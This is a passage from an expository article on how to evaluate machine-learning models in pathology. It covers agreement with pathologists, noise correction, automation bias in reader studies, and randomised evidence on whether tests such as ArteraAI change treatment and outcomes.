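The extremes are very unlikely, though. The term cos γ is what statisticians call the partial correlation, the correlation between model and outcome that remains after allowing for the pathologist's score. To reach 0.69, the model would have to account perfectly for everything about the outcome that the pathologist's score leaves unexplained. If the partial correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2, which seems more realistic, the model's correlation with outcome is between 0.19 and 0.35. High agreement with a prognostic score is therefore decent evidence that a model will be prognostic too. But an agreement study measures only a, and researchers need patients' outcomes to find the partial correlation. (Survival data need hazard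 ratios rather than simple correlations, because many patients are still alive when a study ends, but the same logic applies.)

### Correcting for measurement noise

Some of the disagreement in CATALINA must be noise, because pathologists' scores vary from one reading to the next.

Suppose each score is a true value plus random error, and the errors in the two scores are unrelated. The errors add to the spread of each score but not to what the two have in common, so they pull the correlation down:

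observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

An observed correlation of 0.42 is about the middle of the CATALINA range. If the model's reliability (the share of variance due to real differences between patients) is 0.9 and the pathologists' is 0.7, the corrected correlation is

0.42 / √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.53

These reliabilities are assumptions, and 0.7 is probably too low for the pathologists. Schirris, Voorthuis and colleagues (2025), in *ECTIL*, cite ICCs of 0.77 to 0.94 among pathologists scoring TILs, and CATALINA used an average of several readings, which should be more reliable than a single reading. With 0.9 for both, the corrected figure is only 0.47. For noise to explain the whole gap, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.18. If the model were perfectly repeatable, about four fifths of the variation in the pathologists'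 scores would then have to be error.

So the software and the pathologists were to some extent measuring different things, which may be partly because they count different areas. Martínez Vidal and colleagues note that pathologists estimate an area by comparing the slide with reference pictures, whereas most of their models outlined individual cells and divided the area of immune cells by the area of stroma. Tighter outlines give lower scores. If every score fell in proportion, the ranking of patients would stay the same, so an ICC for absolute agreement would fall but a rank correlation like CATALINA's would not. Choosing a different region of the slide can change both the scores and the ranking.

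The correction doesn't account for errors that the model and the pathologists share, and these errors can make the observed correlation too high rather than too low.

### Four combinations of agreement and prediction

Schirris and colleagues trained their model, ECTIL, directly on pathologists' TIL scores and tested it on young women with triple-negative cancer who had received no chemotherapy or other drug treatment. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the pathologists' scores. For each 10-point rise in the score, the hazard ratio for death was 0.86 with the model and 0.87 with the pathologists.

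van Rijthoven, Aswolinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of computational tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer*, report on TIGER, an international competition to build TIL models. Across eight models and seven sets of patients, the correlation with pathologists averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.26 to 0.85. Agreement was highest on surgical specimens from a Finnish trial, FinHER. Yet among the 188 HER2-positive patients with data on recurrence, who came from that trial, none of the models was significantly associated with it. In triple-negative surgical specimens, all of them were.

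| Agreement | Prediction | Example | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | ECTIL in young women with triple-negative cancer | The model is a plausible substitute for the pathologist in similar patients |
| High | Poor | TIGER models in HER2-positive surgical specimens | The model probably measures the feature, but the feature may not forecast this outcome, or the study may be too small |
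| Low | Good | CATALINA | The model measures something relevant to outcome, but its scores can't replace the pathologist's at the same cut-off |
| Low | Poor | Several TIGER models on biopsies from two of the cohorts | Nothing yet supports using the model for these patients |

What counts as high agreement depends on what is being measured. A correlation of 0.69 is high for TIL models but would be mediocre for two measurements of a tumour's diameter.

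When a model agrees closely with pathologists but predicts outcome poorly, it is useful to check whether the pathologists' own scores predict outcome in the same patients. If they don't, improving the model's agreement won't help. If they do, the model may be missing the small part of the score that predicts outcome, which the correlation bounds allow even when agreement is high. There may also have been too few recurrences to tell. This is a serious concern for the FinHER result, which is based on 188 patients.

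The same check changes how the failures on biopsies should be interpreted. Van Rijthoven and colleagues report that four TIGER models agreed only weakly with pathologists in some of these comparisons, mostly because of how the models drew the tumour boundary. Neither the models nor the pathologists predicted survival in either of the two cohorts concerned. A biopsy samples only a small piece of the tumour, so there may have been too little tissue to predict survival. The results are a reason not to use these models on biopsies, but they can't show that the models would predict survival poorly elsewhere.

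Better agreement with pathologists did sometimes come with better prediction of outcome. The TIGER models that best predicted whether chemotherapy given before surgery would eliminate the tumour were mostly those that agreed best with pathologists. Someone choosing among untested models could reasonably test agreement first, because that is much quicker than testing prediction.

### Does low agreement mean that the model sees more?

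A pathologist estimates a percentage by eye, while software can examine every cell on the slide. When the two disagree, the software may have detected something the pathologist couldn't. Sherene Loi, who led both *Lancet Oncology* studies, says in Peter MacCallum Cancer Centre's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes* that AI may extract information the eye can't readily quantify, such as how immune cells are arranged.

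Low agreement alone is not evidence for this, since a model that measured something irrelevant, such as dust, would also disagree with pathologists. Low agreement combined with good prediction is more informative. In the formula above, if the pathologist's score and the model's score each have a correlation of 0.3 with outcome, the model's partial correlation with outcome depends on how closely the two scores agree. If they correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.07. If they correlate at 0.42, the partial correlation is 0.20, so the model's score must contain useful information that the pathologist's lacks. Combining the scores would then raise the correlation with outcome from 0.30 to about 0.36.

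But by the same calculation, the pathologist's score must also contain useful information that the model's lacks, so neither is necessarily more informative. In CATALINA, the pathologists' score remained strongly prognostic after adjustment for the AI's, while the AI's contribution shrank to borderline significance. Patients with conflicting scores had outcomes close to those expected from the pathologists' scores. If either score captured more of what matters to patients, it was the pathologists', so the press release's headline that AI is "as good as humans" somewhat overstates the AI's performance.

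Agreement of 0.42 between the AI and the pathologist is far too low for the AI to be just counting the same cells more exactly. A more exact count could improve a forecast without any new biology. If a pathologist's score has a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.30 with outcome, an error-free count of the same cells would have a correlation of 0.36 with outcome. But that count would also have a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, with the pathologist's score, which is twice the 0.42 agreement.

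The most direct evidence for the argument would be a locked model score, chosen in advance, that improves predictions of outcome in new patients beyond clinical factors and the pathologist's score. The pathologist's score should preferably be an average of several readings, because a model that adds to a single reading might only be acting as a second opinion, which another pathologist could also provide. When the two scores conflict, patients' outcomes should match the model's score better than the pathologist's. The result should also hold within each hospital.

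APHINITY comes closest, with a score for immune hotspots, places where immune cells cluster. Hotspot scores added prognostic information to every kind of TIL score, including the pathologists' (all P < .01). This supports Loi's suggestion, though the support comes from a different measurement, not from the low agreement between TIL scores. The evidence is also clearer for prognosis than for treatment. According to the conference abstract, the AI's spatial measures did not predict benefit from pertuzumab, although EMJ describes hotspots as also adding information to predictive models. EMJ notes that these measures need independent validation before routine use.

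Other results are mixed. *AI-powered and manual assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in early HER2-positive breast cancer* reports on 262 trial patients. AI scores had a marginal association with event-free survival, and pathologists' scores had none. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of score differ in how well they predict survival. Nader-Marta, Chu and colleagues (2025) found in *Prognostic value of visually and computationally-assessed tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes* that a combined computer index was associated with response to chemotherapy in triple-negative cancer but did not outperform visual scoring.

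A statistically significant improvement in prediction may still be too small to change anyone's treatment, so studies should report how many patients it would reclassify correctly. Wang (2026) did this in *Including tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes into the PREDICT prognostic model* by adding pathologists' TIL scores to PREDICT, a tool for forecasting survival. Among 1,000 patients who had not had chemotherapy, the new version correctly identified a net 19 to 60 more as low-risk and 3 to 10 more as high-risk, depending on the threshold. Researchers could test whether an AI score adds useful information beyond the pathologists' scores by adding it to the new version and counting the correctly reclassified patients again.

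## Studying pathologists who use the model

In most of the lymphocyte studies, software and pathologists scored the slides separately. In hospitals, a pathologist usually sees the software's output and then makes the decision, so patient care depends on how accurate pathologists are when they use it.

### Why the model's accuracy is not the pathologist's

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* describes a test of software that helps pathologists classify liver cancers. On the hardest cases, pathologists working alone were right 76% of the time. With the software, they were right 94.7% of the time when its prediction was correct and 31.0% of the time when it was wrong. If the software is right on a share m of the hard cases, the pathologists' accuracy with it is

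m × 0.947 + (1 − m) × 0.310

Pathologists would be right 88% of the time with software that is 90% accurate, but 69% of the time with software that is 60% accurate, which is worse than with no software. The software would have to be more than 71% accurate to improve their results. These figures are rough, because pathologists may trust a better tool more, and the cases the software gets wrong may also be harder for people.

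Pathologists can also reject good advice, and testing the software alone won't show that either. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, which evaluates a tool for prostate biopsies, acknowledges that its results do not show how pathologists would use, accept or reject the tool's output.

### How a crossover reader study works

In a crossover reader study, the same pathologists read the same cases with and without the software. The researchers first settle a reference diagnosis for each case and randomly divide the pathologists into two groups. One group starts with the software and the other without it, and everyone reads the cases in random order. After a washout period, the groups swap, and everyone reads all the cases again in a new order.

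When the same pathologists read the same cases with and without the software, a skilled reader or an easy slide affects both conditions. Having one group start with the software and the other without it balances the effects of practice. Memory can still hide a benefit, because pathologists who start with the software may recall its answers when they later work alone. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers often separate the two readings by at least a month. They can also analyse only the first round, since nobody has read the cases for the study before then.

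A study can also use different pathologists in each condition, which is one of the split-plot designs in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. No pathologist then reads a case twice, but a difference in skill between the two groups can be mistaken for an effect of the software, so the study needs more readers.

The analysis has to allow for luck in which pathologists took part and in which cases they read. The Obuchowski–Rockette model does this by describing the accuracy of reader j in condition i as

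θᵢⱼ = μᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μᵢ is the average accuracy in that condition, Rⱼ is how much better or worse the reader is than average, (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average this reader gains from the software, and εᵢⱼ is the error due to the particular cases. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same slides. For the average gain from the software, the variance is roughly

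V_readers/r + V_cases/c + V_rest/(rc)

with r readers and c cases. As in the formula from the breast biopsy study, adding cases doesn't shrink the part due to readers.

### Eight pathologists and PulmoFoundation

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, a model for diagnosing lung tissue. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital read 658 cases twice, four weeks apart. In the assisted round, they saw the model's predicted diagnosis but no measure of its confidence.

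| Task | Cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary or metastatic tumour, on biopsy | 129 | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Benign or malignant, on tissue frozen during surgery | 99 | 76.8% | 88.0% |
| Type of lung cancer | 270 | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Where a metastasis came from | 160 | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| All | 658 | 83.2% | 91.7% |

Median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds, and kappa among the pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76. The effect on accuracy was similar in the first round alone, so memory is unlikely to explain it.

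The 8.5-point gain is less precise than the paper suggests. The main analysis linked each pathologist's two readings of a case but treated the 5,264 pairs of readings as independent, which gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points. However, the four junior pathologists gained 12.5 points on average and the four senior ones 4.4. Treating the eight as a random sample of pathologists would give a margin of about 3.6 points, even if everyone within each group had gained the same amount, so the average gain could be anywhere from 5 to 12 points. It is very unlikely to be zero, since all eight improved.

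Six of the eight readers are also authors of the paper. One of them helped design the study and analyse the data, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that readers did not know the study's hypotheses.

The model alone diagnosed 97.7% of cases correctly, with only 15 errors, and was more accurate than the pathologists who used it. In about 340 of the roughly 440 assisted readings that ended in a wrong diagnosis, the correct one was on the screen. These results don't justify leaving the pathologist out, because the model chose from a short list of answers and the researchers had excluded cases without a definite diagnosis. A pathologist at work also has to notice when none of the expected answers fits.

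### Dropping a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion

The clearest sign of automation bias is a reader who abandons a correct judgement for the software's wrong one. Guo and colleagues found this in 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. The rate is low mainly because the model was seldom wrong. It was wrong on 15 cases, and eight pathologists read each one, so 120 readings had a wrong prediction on the screen. The published counts imply that the same pathologists had been right on about 34 of these when they worked alone. They switched to the model's wrong answer in 12 of those 34, or about a third.

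Some of those switches may be ordinary inconsistency. Another 20 correct diagnoses became wrong in the assisted round, at least 19 of them in cases where the model's prediction was right. To separate inconsistency from the model's influence, some pathologists would have to read the cases twice without the software.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a higher rate with less reliable software. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with the software's estimates in view. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a minimum that some genetic tests require. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), experts changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect suggestion, and in 29 they changed an incorrect answer to a correct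 one after seeing a correct suggestion. At that cut-off, changing an answer to agree with the software therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Everyone worked without the software first, so practice may account for some of that improvement.

The team also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source:

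final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × software's estimate

An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the software's estimate of 40% would revise to about 29%, on the other side of the cut-off. It is sensible to give a second estimate some weight, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. However, the experts also moved towards the software's poor estimates, though less strongly. Under a ten-second countdown, the weight they gave the software's estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the software less.

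Software can reduce the number of cancers pathologists miss overall but still cause them to miss some. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without software. They missed an invasive cancer in about 54 of 312 readings without it and 35 with it. In 19 of those 35, the software had also missed the cancer, and in five of the 19, the pathologist had found it when working alone. All 19 misses came from six slides. The software had given each slide a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists did not act on it.

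### How seeing the same answer inflates agreement

Suppose two pathologists and a model are each right on 80% of slides for a yes-or-no feature present on half the slides, and their errors are independent. The pathologists then see the model's answers and adopt them on a randomly chosen share of slides, keeping their own on the rest.

| Share of slides on which each adopts the model's answer | Each pathologist's accuracy | Agreement between them | Kappa | Both wrong |
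|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 4% |
| Half | 80% | 76% | 0.52 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 0.77 | 14% |

Kappa more than doubles, although no pathologist has become more accurate. Agreement with the model rises even faster. A pathologist who adopts the model's answer on half the slides will agree with it on 84% of all slides, up from 68%. Readings made with a model's help are therefore a poor reference standard for that model. High agreement among pathologists who start from the same score, as in the AIM-NASH workflow, is also weak evidence that the score is right.

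Kappa can also rise because pathologists become more accurate. In the PulmoFoundation trial, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. In a yes-or-no task with balanced answers and independent errors, that increase alone would raise kappa from 0.44 to 0.70. The cause is less clear in the larynx study, where kappa between the pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736, but their kappa with the experts' diagnoses rose only about half as much. Part of that gap would appear even with independent errors, but the pathologists missed 19 cancers that the software also missed, which suggests that shared errors contributed.

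Researchers can ask pathologists to record an answer before they see the model's output. They can then measure how often the pathologists agree without help, and whether seeing the output moves their answers towards the truth. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. But people may defend an answer they have already given, so this method can underestimate how much they would rely on output shown from the start.

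Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions, which gives them plenty of errors to study without thousands of cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and 45.5% with a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Both groups relied strongly on the suggestions, but the experiment doesn't show how often this reliance would cause errors in a hospital, where the software should be wrong less often.

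### Prostate biopsies at three English hospitals

The ARTICULATE PRO study tested Paige Prostate, commercial software that marks suspicious areas and grades tumours, in routine work. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,613 cases, 1,049 of which pathologists reported with the software. The pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. After a short pilot, pathologists at two hospitals locked in their own report on each of 386 cases before opening the software's output. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals could look at the output at any time.

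In the locked phase, pathologists changed 21 reports (5.4%) after seeing the output. Nineteen changes revised the tumour's grade, and two revised the diagnosis from benign to cancer or suspected cancer. Local panels of specialists judged that five of the 21 changes (1.3% of all cases) might have affected the patient's care.

The software's suggestions don't explain all of the grade changes. In 10 of the 19, the final grade differed from the software's, and in two of these the software had suggested a higher grade but the final one was lower. The protocol required a colleague's opinion or further staining for 142 cases, mostly because the pathologist and the software disagreed, and this extra review may have caused many of the changes. Sending a random sample of the other cases for the same review would have shown how often review alone changes a report.

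Expecting help from the software also changed the first reading. In the case whose diagnosis changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had noticed the tiny suspicious spot and considered ordering an extra stain, but expected the software to support ordering one. Without software in the study, the pathologist might have ordered the stain straight away.

The study compared workload at baseline and in the last phase. The extra stains in the table use antibodies to help tell cancer from benign tissue.

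| Hospital | Cases with extra stains, before and after | Mean turnaround in hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9%, 24.1% | 163, 131 |
| B | 25.7%, 14.0% | 134, 140 |
| C | 40.0%, 20.7% | 303, 274 |

The fall in staining was statistically significant at every hospital, but the change in turnaround time was significant only at hospital A. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the two years could have contributed. Using fewer stains saves money, but the study had no independent diagnosis to show whether pathologists missed anything by skipping them. The proportions of benign, suspicious and cancerous diagnoses did not change significantly, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

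Browning and colleagues also measured the software's accuracy against the final reports that pathologists wrote with its help. At hospital A, its specificity (the share of benign cases it left unmarked) rose from 59.0% in the locked phase to 89.6% in the last phase, although the software had not changed. This could happen if pathologists leaned towards output they saw from the start. But if they had been accepting false alarms, the share of benign reports should have fallen, and it rose from 15.6% to 19.6%. A different mix of cases therefore probably explains at least part of the change.

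### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

The Utrecht group points out in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice* that the detection of metastases is easier to check than grading, because laboratories can apply an antibody stain whenever the pathologist sees no tumour. The group's CONFIDENT-B trial used this check on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that a breast cancer is likely to reach. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) report on 190 specimens. The hospital switched between working with and without the software every two weeks.

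The main endpoint was how often pathologists needed the stain to find a metastasis. They needed it for 10 of 25 specimens with metastases when they used the software and 15 of 34 when they didn't, a relative risk of 0.91 (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65). After adjustment for the size of the metastases, the relative risk was 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable, since the software group had more of the smallest clusters, which are the hardest to see. But the result is positive only after this adjustment, and it is based on only 59 specimens.

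This endpoint also leaves out the specimens without metastases, which account for most of the staining. Across all specimens, pathologists used the stain on roughly 85% with the software and 79% without it, because more of the specimens in the software group were free of cancer. The reported saving of about €3,000 is an estimate of what the laboratory would otherwise have spent, and it doesn't subtract the cost of the software. The drop in time per specimen, from 6 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 41 seconds, is based on 27 stopwatch measurements, 23 of them of the same pathologist.

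Pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases (those smaller than 2 mm) with the software and 7 of 14 without it. The software marked 9 of the 10, but a pathologist overlooked one of them. That is understandable, because the software made about ten marks per slide, or some 95 per specimen, mostly on harmless structures such as blood vessels.

van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose that patients who had no drug treatment before surgery could go without the stain if a pathologist using the software sees no tumour. They estimate savings of €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the stain remains as a safety net. They rely on the software's record of marking 23 of 24 micrometastases across both groups. But patients would depend on what the pathologist notices, and the relevant figure for that is 8 out of 10, with a confidence interval from 44% to 97.5%.

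### What consistency is worth

Faster reading can free pathologists for other work even if accuracy stays the same. The title of *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports "shorter interpretation time without significant change in diagnostic accuracy". However, to show that faster reading did not reduce accuracy, a study needs a non-inferiority margin set in advance.

Consistency also matters in itself, because two patients with the same tumour should not get different treatment just because different pathologists read their slides. Consistent errors are easier to correct, too. If every pathologist in a laboratory overestimates the percentage of tumour cells by 10 points, the laboratory can raise its cut-off from 25% to 35%. If half overestimate by 10 points and half underestimate by 10, no single cut-off corrects both errors.

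However, a shared mistake affects every similar patient, and a second pathologist who has seen the same output is less likely to catch it. In the two-pathologist example, both were wrong on 4% of slides when they worked independently and on 14% when they usually adopted the model's answer. A laboratory that has two pathologists read each case could keep more of the protection of a second reading by showing the output to only one of them.

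## Measuring whether patients do better

A slide score helps a patient only if it changes what the pathologist reports, the new report changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better for that patient than the old one would have. Most studies of machine-learned features don't examine whether the treatment changes or whether patients do better as a result.

### Where the chain breaks

Even a correct score does not help the patient if the pathologist ignores it or would have written the same report without it. In the English prostate study, a few reports changed in ways that might have affected care, but Browning and colleagues did not follow those patients to see whether they did better.

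A changed report may not change the treatment. The doctor may already have planned chemotherapy because of the tumour's stage, or the patient may be too frail for it or not want it. If the treatment does change, the drug may not work on that kind of tumour, or its side effects may outweigh the benefit. The drug may also prevent a recurrence without lengthening the patient's life, because older patients often die of something else first.

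### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have surgery for colon cancer and 240 of them have a feature like widespread TAF. Without chemotherapy, 10% of patients who lack the feature die within five years. If the feature has a hazard ratio of 1.8, patients who have it have a five-year risk of death of 1 − 0.9^1.8, or 17.3%. Now suppose chemotherapy multiplies everyone's death rate by 0.8.

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
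|---|---|---|
| Patients | 240 | 760 |
| Five-year risk of death, no chemotherapy | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Five-year risk of death, chemotherapy | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Deaths averted by treating the whole group | 8 | 15 |
| Patients treated per death averted | 31 | 52 |

The feature is only prognostic here, but it could still be useful. If patients and doctors think chemotherapy is worth its side effects when it averts one death per 40 patients treated, but not one per 50, doctors can use the feature to decide who should have it. The 15 deaths that chemotherapy would have averted in the larger group would then still happen.

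If chemotherapy instead had no effect on tumours with the feature, treating the 240 patients would avert no deaths and expose all of them to harm. Pathologists would agree on the feature just as well, and its hazard ratio among untreated patients would still be 1.8. A doctor therefore cannot learn from agreement studies, or from survival studies of untreated patients, whether treating these 240 people would save eight lives or none.

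Even if the drug works in everyone, the test could avert at most eight deaths. Suppose pathologists recognise the feature in 80% of the patients who have it, or 192 patients. If half of those would have had chemotherapy anyway, the test can change treatment for the other 96. If 60% of the 96 accept, 58 people have chemotherapy because of the test, and the treatment averts about two deaths.

### Testing for a treatment interaction

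The best data for testing whether a feature is predictive come from trials that assigned the treatment at random, because doctors otherwise tend to give chemotherapy to younger and fitter patients, who would have lived longer anyway. The usual analysis adds a third term to the Cox model:

death rate = h₀(t) × e^(β₁ × treatment + β₂ × feature + β₃ × treatment × feature)

Treatment and feature are each coded 0 or 1. The treatment's hazard ratio is e^β₁ in patients without the feature and e^(β₁ + β₃) in patients with it, so e^β₃ is the second hazard ratio divided by the first. If chemotherapy works equally well in everyone, e^β₃ is 1. If it multiplies the death rate by 0.8 in patients without the feature and has no effect in patients with it, e^β₃ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Researchers use the interaction test to check whether the data are compatible with a value of 1.

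Researchers often test the treatment separately in each group, find a significant benefit in one and not in the other, and call the feature predictive. But the result in the second group may not be significant only because that group was smaller or had fewer deaths.

Interactions are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect in a trial that divides patients equally, the number of deaths needed is about

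d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

For a hazard ratio of 0.8, that is 630 deaths. Detecting an interaction of the same size requires d/[f(1 − f)] deaths, where f is the share of deaths that occur among patients with the feature. In the example, f is a little over a third, so the trial needs about 2,700 deaths. Even if the deaths were split equally between patients with and without the feature, it would need four times as many as for the treatment effect alone.

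In a pancreatic cancer trial, a model passed the prognostic test but failed the predictive one. Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026) describes a test of MULTIPL, which combines slides with clinical and genetic data. The test used PASS-01, a trial that randomly assigned 160 patients to one of two chemotherapy regimens. Patients classified as high-risk by the model died at 1.62 times the rate of the others. But on the main question, which regimen would hold off progression longer, neither MULTIPL nor any other marker tested could predict the answer. A secondary result was more favorable. Patients for whom the model recommended gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel died at 0.47 times the rate on that regimen as on the other. Where it recommended the other regimen, the choice made no difference. With only 160 patients, the trial could have missed any interaction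 between marker and regimen that wasn't very large, so MULTIPL may still have some predictive value.

### The ArteraAI prostate test

The best randomised evidence for a predictive test based on slides comes from prostate cancer. Men who have radiotherapy often also take androgen deprivation therapy (ADT), drugs that block testosterone. ADT lowers the risk that the cancer will spread, but it can cause hot flashes, sexual problems, muscle loss and weak bones. Most men treated with radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases, so many take ADT without benefiting from it.

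*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test from Artera that combines biopsy slides with clinical data. The test estimates how much a man would benefit from ADT and counts men who score above a cut-off as positive. The team trained the final stage of the model on two trials, one in which every man had ADT and one in which none did. The model could therefore have learned differences between the trials rather than the effect of ADT.

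To guard against this during validation, the team locked the model and gave it to separate statisticians. They ran it on data from a third trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of ADT. The median follow-up was 14.9 years. The table shows how many men had distant metastases after 15 years.

| Test result | Men | Radiotherapy alone | Radiotherapy and ADT | Hazard ratio for ADT (95% interval) |
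|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.37. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts it between 0.18 and 0.78, which excludes 1, so this is evidence that the benefit of ADT depends on the test result. ADT prevented metastasis in about one in ten men with a positive result and one in 200 with a negative one. Men with positive and negative results were spread similarly across the usual risk groups, so the test measures more than how aggressive the cancer looks.

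Spratt and colleagues conclude that ADT did not benefit men with a negative result. That is a little too strong, because the interval includes a reduction in metastases of up to 3.7 percentage points.

The evidence on survival is weaker. Deaths from prostate cancer followed the same pattern as metastases, falling with ADT from 12.7% to 2.6% in men who tested positive and from 6.5% to 5.3% in men who tested negative. But the effect of ADT on overall survival did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = .23), nor did its effect on survival without metastasis (P = .31). The team points out that 78% of the deaths in the trial had other causes, which can hide a difference in cancer deaths. This is a good reason not to train the model on overall survival. But a 71-year-old choosing a treatment still cares how long he will live, and the trial doesn't show that following the test would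 help him live longer. It does suggest that he could avoid metastatic cancer, which is an important benefit in itself.

This result comes from one trial, and nobody seems to have repeated it in another. *Personalizing Androgen Deprivation Therapy in Patients With High-risk Localized Prostate Cancer* (Armstrong, 2023) presents a related model validated in a different randomised trial, but that model addresses a different decision, whether men with high-risk cancer need long or short ADT. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, the FDA authorised the company's test for prognosis in July 2025, so the authorisation isn't an endorsement of the predictive claim.

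### What patients did with the result

ASTuTE, an Australian study, examines how the ArteraAI result affects treatment decisions. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers the study's first 200 men, all with intermediate-risk cancer. Each man and his doctor made a provisional decision about ADT, saw the ArteraAI result, and decided again.

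The decision changed in 55 cases (27.5%). Before the test, 74 men planned to have ADT, and 52 of them dropped it. Of the 126 who had not planned to have ADT, three added it. More men dropped ADT than added it mostly because the test was negative for 170 of the 200 men. Only 15% were positive, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408, so results from the older trial may not apply exactly to this group.

The team reports that 85.5% of final decisions matched the test, but 85% would have matched if every man had refused ADT. Kappa is more informative because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Calculated from the published counts, it was 0.10 before the test and 0.39 after it. The test result clearly influenced decisions, but people often overrode it.

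Of the 30 men with a positive result, 17 decided against ADT. That may have been sensible, because the test report also gave each man's risk of metastasis within ten years, and the median among those 17 was only 2.5%. If ADT multiplies that risk by 0.34, about 60 such men would have to take it to prevent one metastasis. Among the 13 who chose ADT, the median risk was 5.1%, so about 30 such men would have to take it to prevent one.

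ASTuTE had no control group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second conversation even without the test. The company that sells the test was a research partner. More importantly, a study of decisions measures a test's influence on them. If the test were wrong about who benefits, just as many men would have given up ADT, and the main result would look the same. The full study plans to enrol 800 men and follow their quality of life and their cancers, but without a comparison group it will be hard to say what the test contributed.

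Researchers can also model the remaining steps. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* simulated 15 years of treatment and found that, compared with giving ADT by risk group, using the test saved $12,296 per patient and added 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, or about four days. The simulation took its treatment effects from RTOG 9408, so it can't independently support them. It also assumed that all the men who tested positive, and no others, would receive ADT, whereas more than half of the Australian men who tested positive didn't receive it.

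### SARIFA and chemotherapy in the Netherlands

No comparable trial evidence exists for tumour cells touching fat. The closest evidence is a study of SARIFA, the feature pathologists found by eye, which is close to a stricter version of TAF. *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues, 2025) examined 730 Dutch patients with stage III or IV cancer. After surgery, 226 had further treatment, mostly chemotherapy, and 504 had none. The table shows adjusted hazard ratios for further treatment compared with surgery alone.

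| | SARIFA-positive | SARIFA-negative | P for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from the cancer | 0.59 (0.44–0.79) | 0.81 (0.59–1.09) | .30 |
| Death from any cause | 0.60 (0.46–0.78) | 0.72 (0.55–0.95) | .55 |

The paper's abstract reports a benefit for SARIFA-positive patients and none for SARIFA-negative ones, which is the shortcut described above. The interaction tests give no good evidence that the treatment worked differently in the two groups. When the team counted only chemotherapy, not radiotherapy, the hazard ratios for death from the cancer moved closer together, to 0.59 and 0.74. SARIFA-negative patients who had treatment also lived significantly longer overall, so it would be a mistake to withhold chemotherapy from them on this evidence.

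The data don't rule out an interaction either. The ratio of the two hazard ratios for cancer death is 0.73, and the published intervals are compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.1.

These treatments were not assigned at random, and there are signs that the treated patients were healthier to begin with. Among SARIFA-negative patients, treatment appears to have reduced deaths from all causes by more than deaths from the cancer, even though chemotherapy doesn't prevent other causes of death such as heart attacks. In the raw counts, 19% of those who had surgery alone died of other causes within ten years, compared with 12% of those who had further treatment. The team adjusted for age but not fitness, and had no data on drugs or doses. Reitsam and colleagues list most of these problems and call for SARIFA to be scored in randomised trials.

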